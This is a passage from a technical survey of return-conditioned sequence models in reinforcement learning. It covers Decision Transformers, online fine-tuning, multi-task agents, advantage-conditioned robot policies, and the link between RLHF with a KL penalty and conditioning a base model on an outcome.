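| Data | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behaviour cloning |
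|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, reward at every step | 77.5 | 83.6 | 38.7 |
| D4RL, reward only at the end | 76.6 | 40.8 | 38.7 |
| Robomimic, machine-generated, reward at every step | 89.6% | 35.2% | 57.2% |
| Robomimic, machine-generated, reward only at the end | 88.2% | 30.0% | 57.2% |
| Robomimic, one skilled person | 83.1% | 45.6% | 91.3% |
| Robomimic, least skilled people | 52.4% | 5.8% | 59.5% |

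CQL did best on D4RL when rewards were frequent, but it was unreliable elsewhere. When the reward came only at the end of a trajectory, CQL's average D4RL score halved, while the Decision Transformer's barely changed. These results favour the Decision Transformer over CQL and plain behaviour cloning, but not over the filtered behaviour cloning that beat it in Omori and colleagues' tests.

Behaviour cloning performed best on every set of human demonstrations, even the worst. Bhargava and colleagues suggest that these datasets, with 200 to 300 demonstrations each, were good enough to imitate but too small for a Decision Transformer. When they mixed in an equal amount of random behaviour, the Decision Transformer became the better choice.

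Data quality affected the two methods differently. Trained on only the best D4RL episodes, CQL reached its highest score with about 5% of the data, while the Decision Transformer needed about 20%. Adding worse episodes sometimes lowered CQL's score but never the Decision Transformer's. With only the worst episodes of the medium-replay data, the Decision Transformer learned somewhat faster than CQL. Adding random behaviour lowered both methods' average scores by less than 10%, but CQL's success rate fell by nearly 100% on one Robomimic task and almost doubled on another.

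CQL's performance fell most as tasks got longer. With skilled demonstrations, behaviour cloning, the Decision Transformer and CQL all had success rates near 100% on the shortest Robomimic task. On longer tasks, cloning declined least, followed by the Decision Transformer. When random behaviour was mixed into the data, the Decision Transformer did best on long tasks and cloning did poorly.

On Atari, five times as much data raised the Decision Transformer's average score 2.5-fold, while a tenfold increase in Ghugare and colleagues' experiments brought almost no improvement. More data helps when the test resembles the recorded trajectories. All of Bhargava and colleagues' benchmarks are deterministic, so their comparison doesn't cover random outcomes, where return labels work worst.

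### Learning from new episodes

An agent that can act in the world could simply try going left and then up. Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022), in *Online Decision Transformer*, train on recordings first and then let the model collect its own episodes:

1. Fill a buffer with the recorded episodes that earned the most.
2. Run one episode with a high request, usually twice an expert's return.
3. Relabel the episode with the returns it actually earned, and swap it for the oldest one in the buffer.
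4. Train on the buffer for 300 updates, then repeat from step 2.

The relabelling in step 3 applies the hindsight idea to returns. The policy also has to be random enough to try new actions, so a constraint keeps its average entropy (a measure of randomness) over each sequence above a minimum. A version that always took its predicted action became unstable.

After 200,000 steps of new experience, Online DT's average score over eight locomotion datasets had risen from 69.4 to 75.6. More than half of that gain came from Hopper medium. The average for Implicit Q-learning (IQL), a value-based method that avoids actions outside the data, rose only from 74.0 to 74.7. On the simplest AntMaze dataset, Online DT's score rose from 53.1 to 88.5, about level with IQL's 89.5.

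The new experience improved the agent but also made the label much less useful for choosing between policies. Before online training, the Hopper model's return rose with the requested return up to about 85% of an expert's. Afterwards, it levelled off once the request reached about 10%, so most requests produced much the same result. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model had concentrated on a single policy.

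### When the first recordings are poor

Online DT relies on its request for a high return producing better behavior than the data contains. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers*, use a one-step task to show why this can fail. The agent picks a number a between −1 and 1 and receives a reward of (a + 1)² if a ≤ 0, or 1 − 2a if a > 0. The best choice is 0, which gives a reward of 1. But the recordings contain only choices near −1, with rewards of about 0, and choices near 1, with rewards of about −1.

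When the operator asks for a return of 1, which the network has never seen, the network may well output a number near −1 again. After relabelling, the new episode teaches it only that such numbers give a return of about 0, which it had already learned. A critic fitted to the same data is more useful because it learns that the return rises with the number chosen, from 0.01 at −0.9 to 0.04 at −0.8. Improving the policy requires this derivative of the return with respect to the action, but the Decision Transformer learns the derivative of the action with respect to the return. In the experiment, Online DT never found the peak, but a value-based algorithm did, both alone and combined with Online DT.

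Yan and colleagues also extend Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound on the shortfall. The bound grows with 1/α, where α is the share of recorded episodes with the requested return. For requests above any return in the data, they prove that 1/α probably grows at least as fast as the square of the request if the possible returns are discrete, and as its 1.5th power in a continuous case. A weaker bound allows a larger shortfall but doesn't prove that one occurs, so the experiments matter more.

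Their remedy adds a critic from TD3, a value-based algorithm that trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate to limit overestimation. The new loss is

‖â − a‖² − 0.1 × Q(s, â)

The second term moves the predicted action towards higher estimated value. TD3 trains Q by bootstrapping. The table gives scores after online training. Scores for the random data are averaged over four simulated bodies, and those in the last column are averaged over all twelve datasets.

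| Method | Random data | All twelve datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Online DT | 17.6 | 55.1 |
| Online DT with TD3 | 66.3 | 88.4 |
| TD3 term only during online training | 69.4 | 87.6 |

On these tasks, imitating relabelled episodes added almost nothing once the critic was included, but it helped on others. On simulated hand tasks, the TD3 term alone often led to collapse during online training, and on the small and medium AntMaze tasks, combining TD3 with imitation did much better. Yan and colleagues found that no version with TD3 solved the largest maze, though a combination with IQL worked reasonably well there.

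### Why later work drops the relabelling

Much of the recent progress in reasoning language models has come from training on reward with algorithms such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Luo and Zhu (2026), in *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients*, apply GRPO to Decision Transformers and remove the imitation loss. They found they also had to remove hindsight relabelling.

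GRPO reuses actions that a slightly older version of the policy chose. It corrects for the change in policy with the ratio

π_new(a | s, g) / π_old(a | s, g)

where g is the return label. Suppose the operator requested 100 and the old policy chose an action with probability 0.5. The episode earned 40, so relabelling changes g to 40. With that label, the old policy would have chosen the action with a probability of only 0.01. If the new policy gives it 0.03, the ratio is 3, even if neither policy's behaviour at a request of 100 has changed at all. In Luo and Zhu's tests such ratios became highly unstable, and on a door-opening task the model learned nothing until they kept the original labels. They give the same explanation for Yan and colleagues' failure with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that uses the same kind of ratio.

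GRPO scores each attempt against others from the same starting point. For language models, an attempt is a whole response. Luo and Zhu found that whole episodes gave too little information about which actions mattered, so they return the simulator to a state from the middle of an episode and try several short continuations. If four continuations earn rewards of 2, 4, 4 and 6, subtracting the mean of 4 and dividing by the standard deviation of about 1.4 gives scores of −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes the actions in the last continuation more likely and those in the first less likely. Luo and Zhu start more often from states where the policy's choice of action is uncertain.

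| Tasks | Before online training | Online DT | Online DT with TD3 | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, random data | 12.7 | 20.1 | 82.3 | 107.7 | 106.7 |
| Locomotion, medium and medium-replay data | 59.9 | 85.1 | 111.2 | 116.7 | 129.6 |
| Simulated hand | 13.6 | 8.1 | 97.9 | 65.2 | 109.2 |
| AntMaze, two datasets | 57.5 | 76.5 | 99.5 | 23.5 | 96.9 |

Agents that began with random recordings ended up above the expert level of 100 on average. GRPO and PPO needed far fewer network updates than the other methods, but they took several times to tens of times as many steps in the environment because they can't keep reusing old episodes. The comparison therefore shows the final level each method reached, but gives little evidence of which one learns most from a limited number of trials.

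A simulator can easily be reset to an exact earlier state, but a physical robot usually can't. For cases where resetting is impossible, Luo and Zhu score individual actions with a value function from TD3. This version also performed well, but it reintroduces bootstrapping. In every version, the return label is little more than a fixed input during online training. The loss rewards high returns and doesn't check whether the policy still produces a low return when conditioned on one.

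The advantage of reward-based updates may depend on having new episodes to learn from. In *The State of Reinforcement Finetuning for Transformer-Based Agents*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted pretrained Decision Transformers to new tasks with only 50 recorded episodes. When they updated the whole network, plain imitation averaged a score of 336, compared with 330 for PPO, 325 for GRPO and 313 for CQL. Imitation with an added value term, much like the one Yan and colleagues used, averaged 372. Most of its lead came from one set of robot-arm tasks, and the averages combine raw scores on different scales.

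## One pretrained model that holds many policies

The models described so far each learned one task, and the return label selected how well to do it. When a model has learned many tasks, its prompt also has to settle which one to do. Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a five-cell corridor and can't detect the charging dock from a distance. The dock is at the left end in half of the recorded episodes and at the right end in the other half. The direct route earns 9 in both cases, so a perfect model asked for a return of 9 goes left half the time, wherever the dock is. Other prompts carry different information:

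| Prompt | Example in the corridor | What it selects |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome label | a return of 9 | the level of skill |
| Demonstration | a recorded episode that ends at the left dock | the task, at the demonstrator's level of skill |
| Instruction | "go to the left dock" | the task |
| History of attempts | the robot's own earlier trip to the right end, where it found nothing | what a learner would try next |

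If a set of fixed policies π₁, π₂, … produced the recordings, an ideal predictor weights each policy by its probability given the prompt:

P(a | s, prompt) = Σₖ P(πₖ | s, prompt) × πₖ(a | s)

For example, suppose half of the recordings come from a policy that goes left 90% of the time and half from one that goes left 10% of the time. Without a prompt, the model goes left half the time. A demonstration with one left move raises the probability of the left-going policy to 90%, so the model goes left with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After three left moves, the model copies the left-going policy almost exactly, even though its weights haven't changed.

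Without a demonstration, the model's own first move has the same effect. If it goes left, it will probably keep going left, even though the dock's position didn't influence that first move. Ortega and colleagues described this as self-delusion.

### Many Atari games in one network

In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained models of 10, 40 and 200 million parameters, each to play 41 Atari games. They used 4.1 billion steps of data, the full, unfiltered training records of two of Agarwal and colleagues' DQN agents for each game. The screen shows which game is running, so the return label is needed only to select the level of skill.

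A fixed target would work badly here, because a return that is easy in one game may be impossible in another. Lee and colleagues therefore put the return-to-go after the observation instead of before it, and trained the model to predict it. At run time, a program samples a return R with probability proportional to

P_model(R | history) × exp(κ × (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)), with κ = 10

and the model then predicts an action to match. The returns run from −20 to 100, because the dataset clips each reward to between −1 and 1. Suppose the model gives a return of 30 a probability of 0.20 and a return of 60 a probability of 0.05. The second factor favours 60 by e^2.5, or about 12 to 1, which makes 60 three times as likely as 30.

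This is the exponential weighting that Kumar, Peng and Levine derived in 2019, with β = 12. The program reapplies it at every step, much as in the shortest-path experiment, so the target can rise during an episode if the model predicts that a better result has become plausible. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) instead derives a target for each game from the recorded data.

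The 200-million-parameter model's interquartile mean score, the average over the middle half of the games, was 126% of human level, compared with 101% for the training data. Models trained on a single game still did better. Training took so long that the team trained each model only once, so the spread between runs is unknown.

The return label helped, as the Decision Transformer beat a cloning transformer of the same design in 31 of the 41 games. Lee and colleagues also trained 40-million-parameter models on only the top 10% of episodes. This filtering improved cloning, but the Decision Transformer trained on all episodes still did better than filtered cloning, and it did worse when trained on only the filtered episodes. The earlier locomotion results had left it unclear whether poor episodes help a return-conditioned model, but they did help in this much larger dataset.

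Pretraining also helped with new games. The team held out five games from pretraining, then fine-tuned the model on 1% of the data for each, without filtering for quality. It did better than models pretrained with the other methods they tried, and larger models adapted better than smaller ones.

### Value learning at the same scale

The scaling results seemed to strongly favour sequence modelling. The Decision Transformer's score kept rising as the network grew twentyfold, while CQL's did not improve. On the held-out games, larger CQL networks did much worse. Lee and colleagues attributed CQL's poor scaling to bootstrapping, which they found less stable in larger networks.

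Six months later, *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022) reported the opposite result on 40 of these games. Its method, scaled Q-learning, makes three main changes to CQL. It uses a large residual network (a standard design for image recognition), rescales the network's internal features to a fixed length, and trains the value function to predict probabilities for a range of returns instead of one average. Lee and colleagues' CQL already predicted such probabilities, so the third change alone can't explain the difference.

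| Training data | Level of the data | Decision Transformer | Scaled Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The DQN agent's whole training run | 93.5% | 111.8% | 114.1% |
| The first 20% of that run | 51% | 30.6% | 77.8% |

On the full data, the two methods' scores are too close to separate with one training run each, though scaled Q-learning used 80 million parameters and the Decision Transformer used 200 million. On the early data, the Decision Transformer scored below the recordings it learned from, while scaled Q-learning scored well above them. The early data contain few good episodes, so a method has to combine useful parts of poor ones, which bootstrapping can do. The advantage of return labels at this scale therefore depends on having good play in the data. Scaled Q-learning's scores also rose with network size, so the original scaling result shows that one version of CQL scaled badly.

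Value learning can also scale with a transformer. In *Scaling Offline Model-Based RL via Jointly-Optimized World-Action Model Pretraining*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2024) trained one transformer to predict the next screen and reward and to estimate values with CQL. They found that the prediction task stabilised the value estimates. At run time, their agent searches a few steps ahead in its own predictions before it acts, which helps correct poor value estimates. With 150 million parameters and a tenth of the usual data, it reached 78.9% of human level on 15 games, and larger versions did better than smaller ones.

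*Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer* (2025) reports that performance falls as the number of tasks grows, and that enlarging the network is not enough to prevent this. The paper instead uses a mixture of experts, a network divided into parts that each handle fewer tasks, and this worked on as many as 160 tasks.

### Gato and selection by demonstration

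*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepMind's Gato, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained without return labels on 604 tasks. Of these, 596 are control tasks, such as playing Atari games, moving simulated robots and stacking blocks with a real robot arm, and the rest use text and captioned images. Gato represents all its data as tokens, including words, image patches, joint positions and button presses, but the training loss covers only text and actions.

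Many of these tasks look alike at the start, so the model needs a prompt to tell them apart. Reed and colleagues began a quarter of the training sequences with part of another episode from the same agent doing the same task. Half of these prompts came from the end of an episode, which often shows the goal. At run time, the operator prompts the model with the first 1,024 tokens of a successful demonstration. Some tasks, such as those in BabyAI, a set of simple grid worlds, also include a written instruction.

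The demonstration selects the task but little else, because the team had filtered out most of the weaker behaviour by keeping only episodes that earned at least 80% of an expert's return. Gato is therefore a large-scale example of filtered imitation, with one network that performs many tasks but has only a narrow range of skill at each.

Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the control tasks, on a scale where 0% is random behaviour and 100% is the expert level. It matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games, but did not match the specialist reinforcement learning agents that had produced its training data. Gato shows that one sequence model can store and select hundreds of policies, but most of those policies first came from optimising a reward.

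### What pretraining on text transfers

Text is much easier to collect than recordings of robots. Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022), in *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, tested whether a model that had learned to predict text would learn control more easily. They pretrained a network the size of the Decision Transformer on Wikipedia articles and then trained it on the D4RL locomotion data, which contain no language. They also tried the larger language model GPT-2 and a model pretrained on images.

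| Starting point | Average over nine datasets | Training time on Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 74.7 | 2 h 47 min |
| Wikipedia | 78.3 | 36 min |
| GPT-2 | 80.1 | 1 h 2 min |
| Images | 3.7 | did not converge |

Reid and colleagues report that their pretrained models trained three to six times faster than the baseline. In the three tasks for which they give times, the Wikipedia model was 4.2 to 4.6 times faster and GPT-2 was 2.2 to 2.7 times faster. These times exclude the six hours of pretraining on Wikipedia. Some of the speed-up may also come from the code, because the team used their own code for the pretrained models and the original code for the baseline. They foresaw a future in which "everyone should use a pre-trained language model for offline RL".

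Takagi (2022), in *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, examined the networks' internals to find out what transfers. The pretrained GPT-2's internal representations changed a great deal during training on control, and ended up with less information about the data than those of a network that started from random weights. However, most of its weights barely changed, and the distances over which its attention layers gathered information also stayed nearly the same. Takagi concludes that the model benefits from a way of using context that it learned from text.

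The main evidence for this comes from training with a context of one step. On Hopper, GPT-2 still scored 83.7, while the randomly initialised network scored −0.24. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the two finished within about a point of each other. Takagi used a single random seed, and Emmons and colleagues' two-layer network learned locomotion tasks without any earlier steps, so the random network's failure on Hopper may mean only that training went wrong from that starting point. In that case, pretraining may have helped by providing weights that are easier to train.

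A later experiment supports the simpler explanation. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) replaced Wikipedia with meaningless sequences of 100 symbols, in which each symbol depends only on the previous one, with probabilities chosen at random. Over twelve datasets with 20 training runs each, the average score was 67.7 without pretraining, 69.9 with Wikipedia and 73.6 with the meaningless sequences. Pretraining on these sequences took only 3% as much computation as pretraining on Wikipedia. Even symbols drawn independently at random did at least as well as Wikipedia. A similar kind of pretraining also improved CQL, which uses no transformer. On these tasks, the benefit doesn't come from knowledge or policies described in the text. The result does not apply to tasks with written instructions, where the meaning of words matters.

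### Learning within the prompt

*In-context reinforcement learning* means that a model improves at a task as its input fills with its own attempts, while its weights stay fixed. Neither Gato nor the Multi-Game Decision Transformer does this. Gato's training data mostly show skills that agents had already learned, and the Multi-Game model sees only four frames at a time, far too few to show an agent learning.

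Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, get this behaviour by changing what the model imitates. They run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks and save each complete training history, from the first attempts to the last. A transformer then learns to predict the next action from a long stretch of that history, with the loss

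L = −Σ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

where oₜ is the current observation and hₜ₋₁ contains the earlier observations, actions and rewards, including those from previous episodes. The model gets no return label. In the recordings, a series of poor episodes usually comes before slightly better ones, so an accurate prediction has to include the improvement.

One test task for Algorithm Distillation is a dark room, a grid of 9 × 9 cells with an invisible goal. The agent observes its position, starts each episode in the centre and has 20 steps to find the goal. Fixed behaviour can't solve a new room reliably, because the goal could be in any cell. The agent has to search in early episodes and then return to where it earned a reward. Algorithm Distillation learned to search this way, including in a 3D maze that the agent observes only as images. It also needed less experience on a new task than the algorithm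 it had imitated.

A test with ten slot machines shows why the learning histories matter. Rewards usually came from the odd-numbered machines during training and from the even-numbered ones during testing. Algorithm Distillation performed better after this change than RL², an earlier method that uses reinforcement learning to train a network to adapt. A transformer trained only on expert episodes did poorly under both arrangements, since experts rarely demonstrate what to do after a bad choice.

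The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), described in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023), has a different training target. It receives a state and a set of recorded interactions with a task, and it learns to predict the best action for that state. The interactions can come from a poor policy, but whoever prepares the training data has to know the best action in each training task.

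This target makes the model behave like *posterior sampling*, a well-studied method for balancing exploration against reward. An agent using that method keeps a probability for each task it might be facing, draws one task at random from those probabilities and acts as if it were the true one. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes a trained DPT as implicitly following the same steps. The reason is visible in what the loss teaches it to predict. With a dataset D and possible tasks τ, an ideal model outputs

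P(a is best | s, D) = Σ P(τ | D), summed over the tasks τ in which a is the best action in s

Suppose one of two slot machines, A and B, pays 80% of the time and the other 20%, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The model receives one recorded play, in which A paid. The probability that A is the good machine is now 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%, so a program that samples from the model's prediction plays A 80% of the time, as posterior sampling would. The program still sometimes plays B, which is useful because A's single win may have been luck. As more plays fill the prompt, the probability concentrates on the good machine and the program explores less.

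The target also avoids self-delusion if whoever chose the recorded actions didn't know which task it was. The model then can't learn anything about the task from the choice of actions, only from their results. Similarly, in Ortega and colleagues' counterfactual teaching, an informed expert supplies the right answer while an uninformed player acts. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) places DPT in a general scheme where one algorithm collects the interactions and another supplies the actions to imitate. In Algorithm Distillation, the same algorithm does both.

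DPT can learn faster on a new task than the algorithms that produced its data, but someone must first solve every training task to supply the best actions for that data. Algorithm Distillation doesn't need known best actions, but someone must run a complete reinforcement learning process on each training task. Both methods avoid optimisation at run time by doing a great deal of it beforehand.

### Robots that condition on advantage

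Many current robot policies are *vision-language-action models*, which take in camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction, and output movements. Most start from a model pretrained on images and text, then learn by imitating people who operate robots remotely. The instruction selects the task, but imitation alone gives the user no way to ask for a fast, reliable attempt instead of a clumsy one.

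RECAP, a method the robotics company Physical Intelligence introduced in November 2025, adds an outcome label for this purpose and produces a model called π∗0.6. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) explain in *π∗0.6* that training begins with a value function. Each step gets a reward of −1, success ends the episode with a reward of 0, and failure brings a large negative reward. A network learns to predict the return-to-go from the camera images and the instruction, so in episodes that go well the value is minus the number of steps left. It learns from complete recorded returns, without bootstrapping.

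The value function then labels the actions. For each short sequence of movements, a program computes the advantage

A = (sum of the next N rewards) + V(state after N steps) − V(current state)

Suppose a robot folding a shirt has a value of −100, and 50 steps later it has a value of −30. The advantage is −50 − 30 + 100 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of what the value function predicted. If the robot had crumpled the shirt and the value had become −90, the advantage would have been −40. The program compares the advantage with a threshold for the task and adds "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the model's text input, just before the actions.

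The policy trains on all of this data, good and bad. If the robot makes a mistake during an attempt, a person can take over to correct it, and those corrections always get the positive label. At run time, the input always contains "Advantage: positive". The operator doesn't have to guess an achievable return or subtract from it after each step, and the value function is no longer needed.

By Bayes' rule, conditioning on the label reweights the recorded behaviour, as described earlier for returns. A further adjustment can exaggerate the difference between predictions made with and without the label. Amin and colleagues found that a strong adjustment can make movements aggressive, so they preferred to control the effect through the threshold.

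Advantages have two benefits over returns. They compare an action with what was likely from the same situation, so an episode gets no special credit for starting with a neatly placed shirt. They can also pass information between episodes. In the earlier stitching example, going right from A earned 5 and going left led to M. From M, one recorded episode earned 2 and another, which began in B, earned 10. The average value is 6 at M and 3.5 at A. If N is one step, going left from A has an advantage of 6 − 3.5 = 2.5 and going right has one of 5 − 3.5 = 1.5. With a threshold of 2, only the left move at A and the upward move at M are labelled positive. The model would therefore find the best route, which no recorded episode took. If N covered the whole episode, the left move would have an advantage of only 2 − 3.5 = −1.5, so any threshold that labelled it positive would label the right move positive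 too. Luck within the N steps can still distort the label.

After pretraining the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, the team fine-tuned a separate copy for each task and improved it in rounds. In each round, robots attempted the task, people marked each attempt as a success or failure, and the team retrained the value function and then the policy on all the data. The tasks were making espresso, assembling boxes and folding laundry, and each attempt took 5 to 15 minutes.

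Successful attempts per hour more than doubled on espresso and the harder laundry task, compared with a version fine-tuned only on selected demonstrations. The failure rate roughly halved. Success rates reached at least 90% on every task except the harder laundry one. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping, and according to Physical Intelligence, another folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home.

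Two smaller experiments used no human corrections. On T-shirts, two rounds of 300 attempts each raised successes per hour by 50%. In a test where the shirt started in a position that usually caused a mistake, two rounds of 600 attempts raised the success rate to 97%. These results are strong evidence that the method can improve on imitation in real tasks, but weaker evidence of the label's own effect, because the robots were also collecting new experience and the value function was being trained on it.

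Amin and colleagues tested the label more directly by training on the same data in other ways. PPO and a method that imitates high-advantage actions more strongly than others both did much worse on laundry than training with the label. The comparison with PPO is limited, because PPO is designed to learn from fresh attempts by the current policy, as in Luo and Zhu's simulations, and here it was trained on stored data from older policies.

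RECAP therefore keeps the Decision Transformer's way of choosing behaviour but uses a value function, which the Decision Transformer was originally meant to avoid. It is also less convenient than a single model, because each task has its own fine-tuned copy. Fine-tuning each copy takes an average of about 200 hours on an H100 processor per round.

### Robot models in 2026

Later work has tried to recover that convenience. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7*, released in April 2026, is a single model that matches the fine-tuned specialists on a wide range of tasks. It also follows new instructions and shows what the company calls the first signs of recombining skills, such as folding laundry with a type of robot for which the company had no laundry data. Besides prompting, the company uses reinforcement learning. In March it presented a fast online method for precise tasks that builds on the pretrained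 model's internal representation.

Other groups have studied how to produce and use the label. In χ0, another robot policy, a network estimates advantages by comparing pairs within each stage of a task, then converts them into positive or negative labels. *ALIGN* (2026) trains a network to predict the label directly, without a numerical score. It also studies how to feed the label into the part of the model that produces movements. Kumar, Peng and Levine faced the same issue when their network ignored the target return.

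Policies can also come from video models. The internet has far more video of people handling objects than any company has of robots, but that video doesn't include motor commands. Models pretrained to generate video learn how objects move, and several 2026 projects turn these models into robot controllers. DreamZero, from *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), generates the upcoming video and the robot's actions together. The predicted video serves as a plan, and the actions are the movements that would carry it out.

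The projects differ in how they connect video to movement. DreamZero adds a separate component for actions. *Action Images* (2026) argues that such components leave much of the pretrained knowledge unused, and instead draws the arm's movements as images from several viewpoints so the video model itself can generate them. *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* (2026) keeps two components but pretrains the policy on videos with written descriptions and no recorded actions. It then uses recordings from a particular robot to learn that robot's controls.

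In these systems, an instruction selects the task from what the model has learned about the visible world. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) points out that a video prediction used for control must obey physics and follow from the robot's actions, as well as look realistic. Even an accurate prediction of how someone would usually fold a shirt may not show the fastest or most reliable way to do it. Choosing among possible futures requires an outcome label or some other measure of how good each one is, which ordinary video does not provide.

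## Conditioning a language model compared with training it on reward

Developers shape language models mainly by training them on reward. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF usually includes a KL penalty, and with that penalty the best possible result of training is a reweighted copy of the base model. In some cases, this copy is exactly the distribution that conditioning the base model on a wanted outcome would give, even though the two methods seem very different.

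### From a reward to a reweighted model

Let π₀(x) be the probability that the base model gives to a text x, let r(x) be the reward for that text, and let π be the model during training. Training maximises

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the expected value is over texts that π generates, and β sets the cost of moving away from the base model. Now define a reweighted model

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

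where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(x) = β ln(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β ln Z. After substituting this into J, the π₀ terms cancel:

J(π) = β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so J is highest when π = π*.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this result as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the evidence. Kumar, Peng and Levine derived the same exponential weights for returns in 2019.

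Suppose the reward is 1 for an answer that passes a test and 0 for one that fails. The weight of a passing answer relative to a failing one is then exp(1/β), which grows without limit as β approaches 0. In the limit, failing answers have probability 0 and passing answers keep their relative probabilities, which gives π₀(x | pass), the base model conditioned on passing.

A graded reward can give the same result without taking a limit. If r(x) is the log probability that a reader approves of x, and β is 1, the weight exp(r(x)) is that probability. The optimum is therefore the base model conditioned on approval, by the same Bayes formula that applies to return labels.

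Marks (2022) presents the equivalence in an appendix to *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* and describes how to reach the optimum with a Decision Transformer, without training on reward. A program samples a return R with probability proportional to P_model(R) × exp(R/β), and the model then generates a trajectory conditioned on R. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer samples its targets in nearly the same way.

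If one text has the highest reward, a model trained on reward without the penalty should produce that text every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this *distribution collapse*, and they argue that staying close to a target distribution explains RLHF's success better than maximising reward does. They concede that variety may matter less in tasks such as translation, where a user wants only the best output. With a pass/fail reward and no penalty, every model that always passes is equally good, including both the conditioned base model and a model that gives one memorised answer to each question.

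### A model that passes 1% of the time

Suppose the base model passes a test on 1% of its attempts at every question. With β = 0.2, a passing answer gets a weight of exp(5), or about 148, so the optimum passes with probability

0.01 × 148 / (0.01 × 148 + 0.99) ≈ 0.60

A common alternative to training is *best-of-n sampling*, in which a program generates n answers, scores them all and returns the best. If each answer has a 1% chance of passing and n = 100, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. A program could also keep sampling until an answer passes, which is equivalent to conditioning the base model exactly on passing. The conditioned distribution's divergence from the base model is ln(1/0.01) = ln 100, about 4.6 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms).

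| Method | Pass rate | Divergence from the base model | Cost before use | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | 0 | none | 1 sample |
| Reward training, β = 0.2 | 60% | 2.1 nats | many scored samples and updates | 1 sample |
| Best of 100 | 63% | 2.3 nats | none | 100 samples and their scores |
| Sampling until one passes | 100% | 4.6 nats | none | 100 samples on average, with scores |
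| Perfectly learned "pass" label | 100% | 4.6 nats | labelled samples and training | 1 sample |

The penalty keeps reward training at a 60% pass rate here. The optimal policy scores 0.60 − 0.2 × 2.1 = 0.18 on the objective, while exact conditioning scores 1 − 0.2 × 4.6 = 0.08. Halving β to 0.1 would raise the optimal pass rate to 99.6%.

If best-of-100 picks at random among passing answers, or among failing ones when none pass, it also keeps the base model's proportions within each group. Its output then has exactly the same distribution as that of a model trained optimally with β ≈ 0.194. The methods in the table therefore differ more in when they use compute than in the behaviour they aim for. Best-of-n suits a few difficult questions with a reliable test. For a service that answers a million questions, best-of-100 has to generate 100 million answers, so training once is likely to take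 less compute. Best-of-n also needs the test at run time, which a trained model does not.

The 63% figure holds only if every question has the same pass rate. If the base model always solved one question in a hundred and never solved the others, 100 samples per question would still solve only 1% of the questions. The exact formulas for reward training and conditioning have the same limit, because they multiply the base model's probabilities, so a probability of zero stays zero.

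### Where the equivalence stops

The proof describes the optimum, which training may not reach. For example, if a model passes 1% of the time and GRPO compares eight attempts, all eight fail about 92% of the time, and the comparison provides no training signal. Conditional training has a similar shortage of successes, because only 1% of its samples would have the "pass" label.

The two kinds of training also make different errors when the network can't represent the target exactly. Reward training minimises KL(π ‖ π*), which heavily penalises producing text that the target almost never produces. Training on labelled examples minimises KL(π* ‖ π), which heavily penalises leaving out text that the target produces. Suppose the target uses two kinds of proof equally often and a model always uses the first kind. Then KL(π ‖ π*) is only ln 2, or 0.69, but KL(π* ‖ π) is infinite. Reward training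 therefore tolerates a loss of variety more, while training on labelled examples tends to cover everything in the data, including some poor imitations.

A learned reward can also be wrong. Suppose a judge approves every correct answer and 1% of incorrect ones. If only 1% of the model's answers are correct, nearly half of the approved answers are incorrect, and conditioning on approval reproduces that mixture. Reward training on the same judge with a small penalty has the same mixture as its optimum, but without a penalty it could settle entirely on incorrect answers that the judge approves. With a numerical reward and β = 0.2, overrating an answer by 1 point multiplies its probability relative to other answers by 148. A single "good" label limits this effect because an answer gains nothing from scoring further above the threshold.

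The KL penalty helps less against such errors than one might expect from the formula. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments in which an explicit penalty increased the learned reward at a given divergence but not the true reward. The penalty often had little more effect than stopping training early.

A weakness of conditioning is that a model may learn a label only partly. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) shows that the algebra still works for whole trajectories when an agent acts in an environment. But the algebra also reweights the environment's chance outcomes, which the agent can't reproduce.

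### Quark

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, brought the Decision Transformer's label to language models and added a loop that collects new samples:

1. The model completes a set of prompts, and a program scores each completion.
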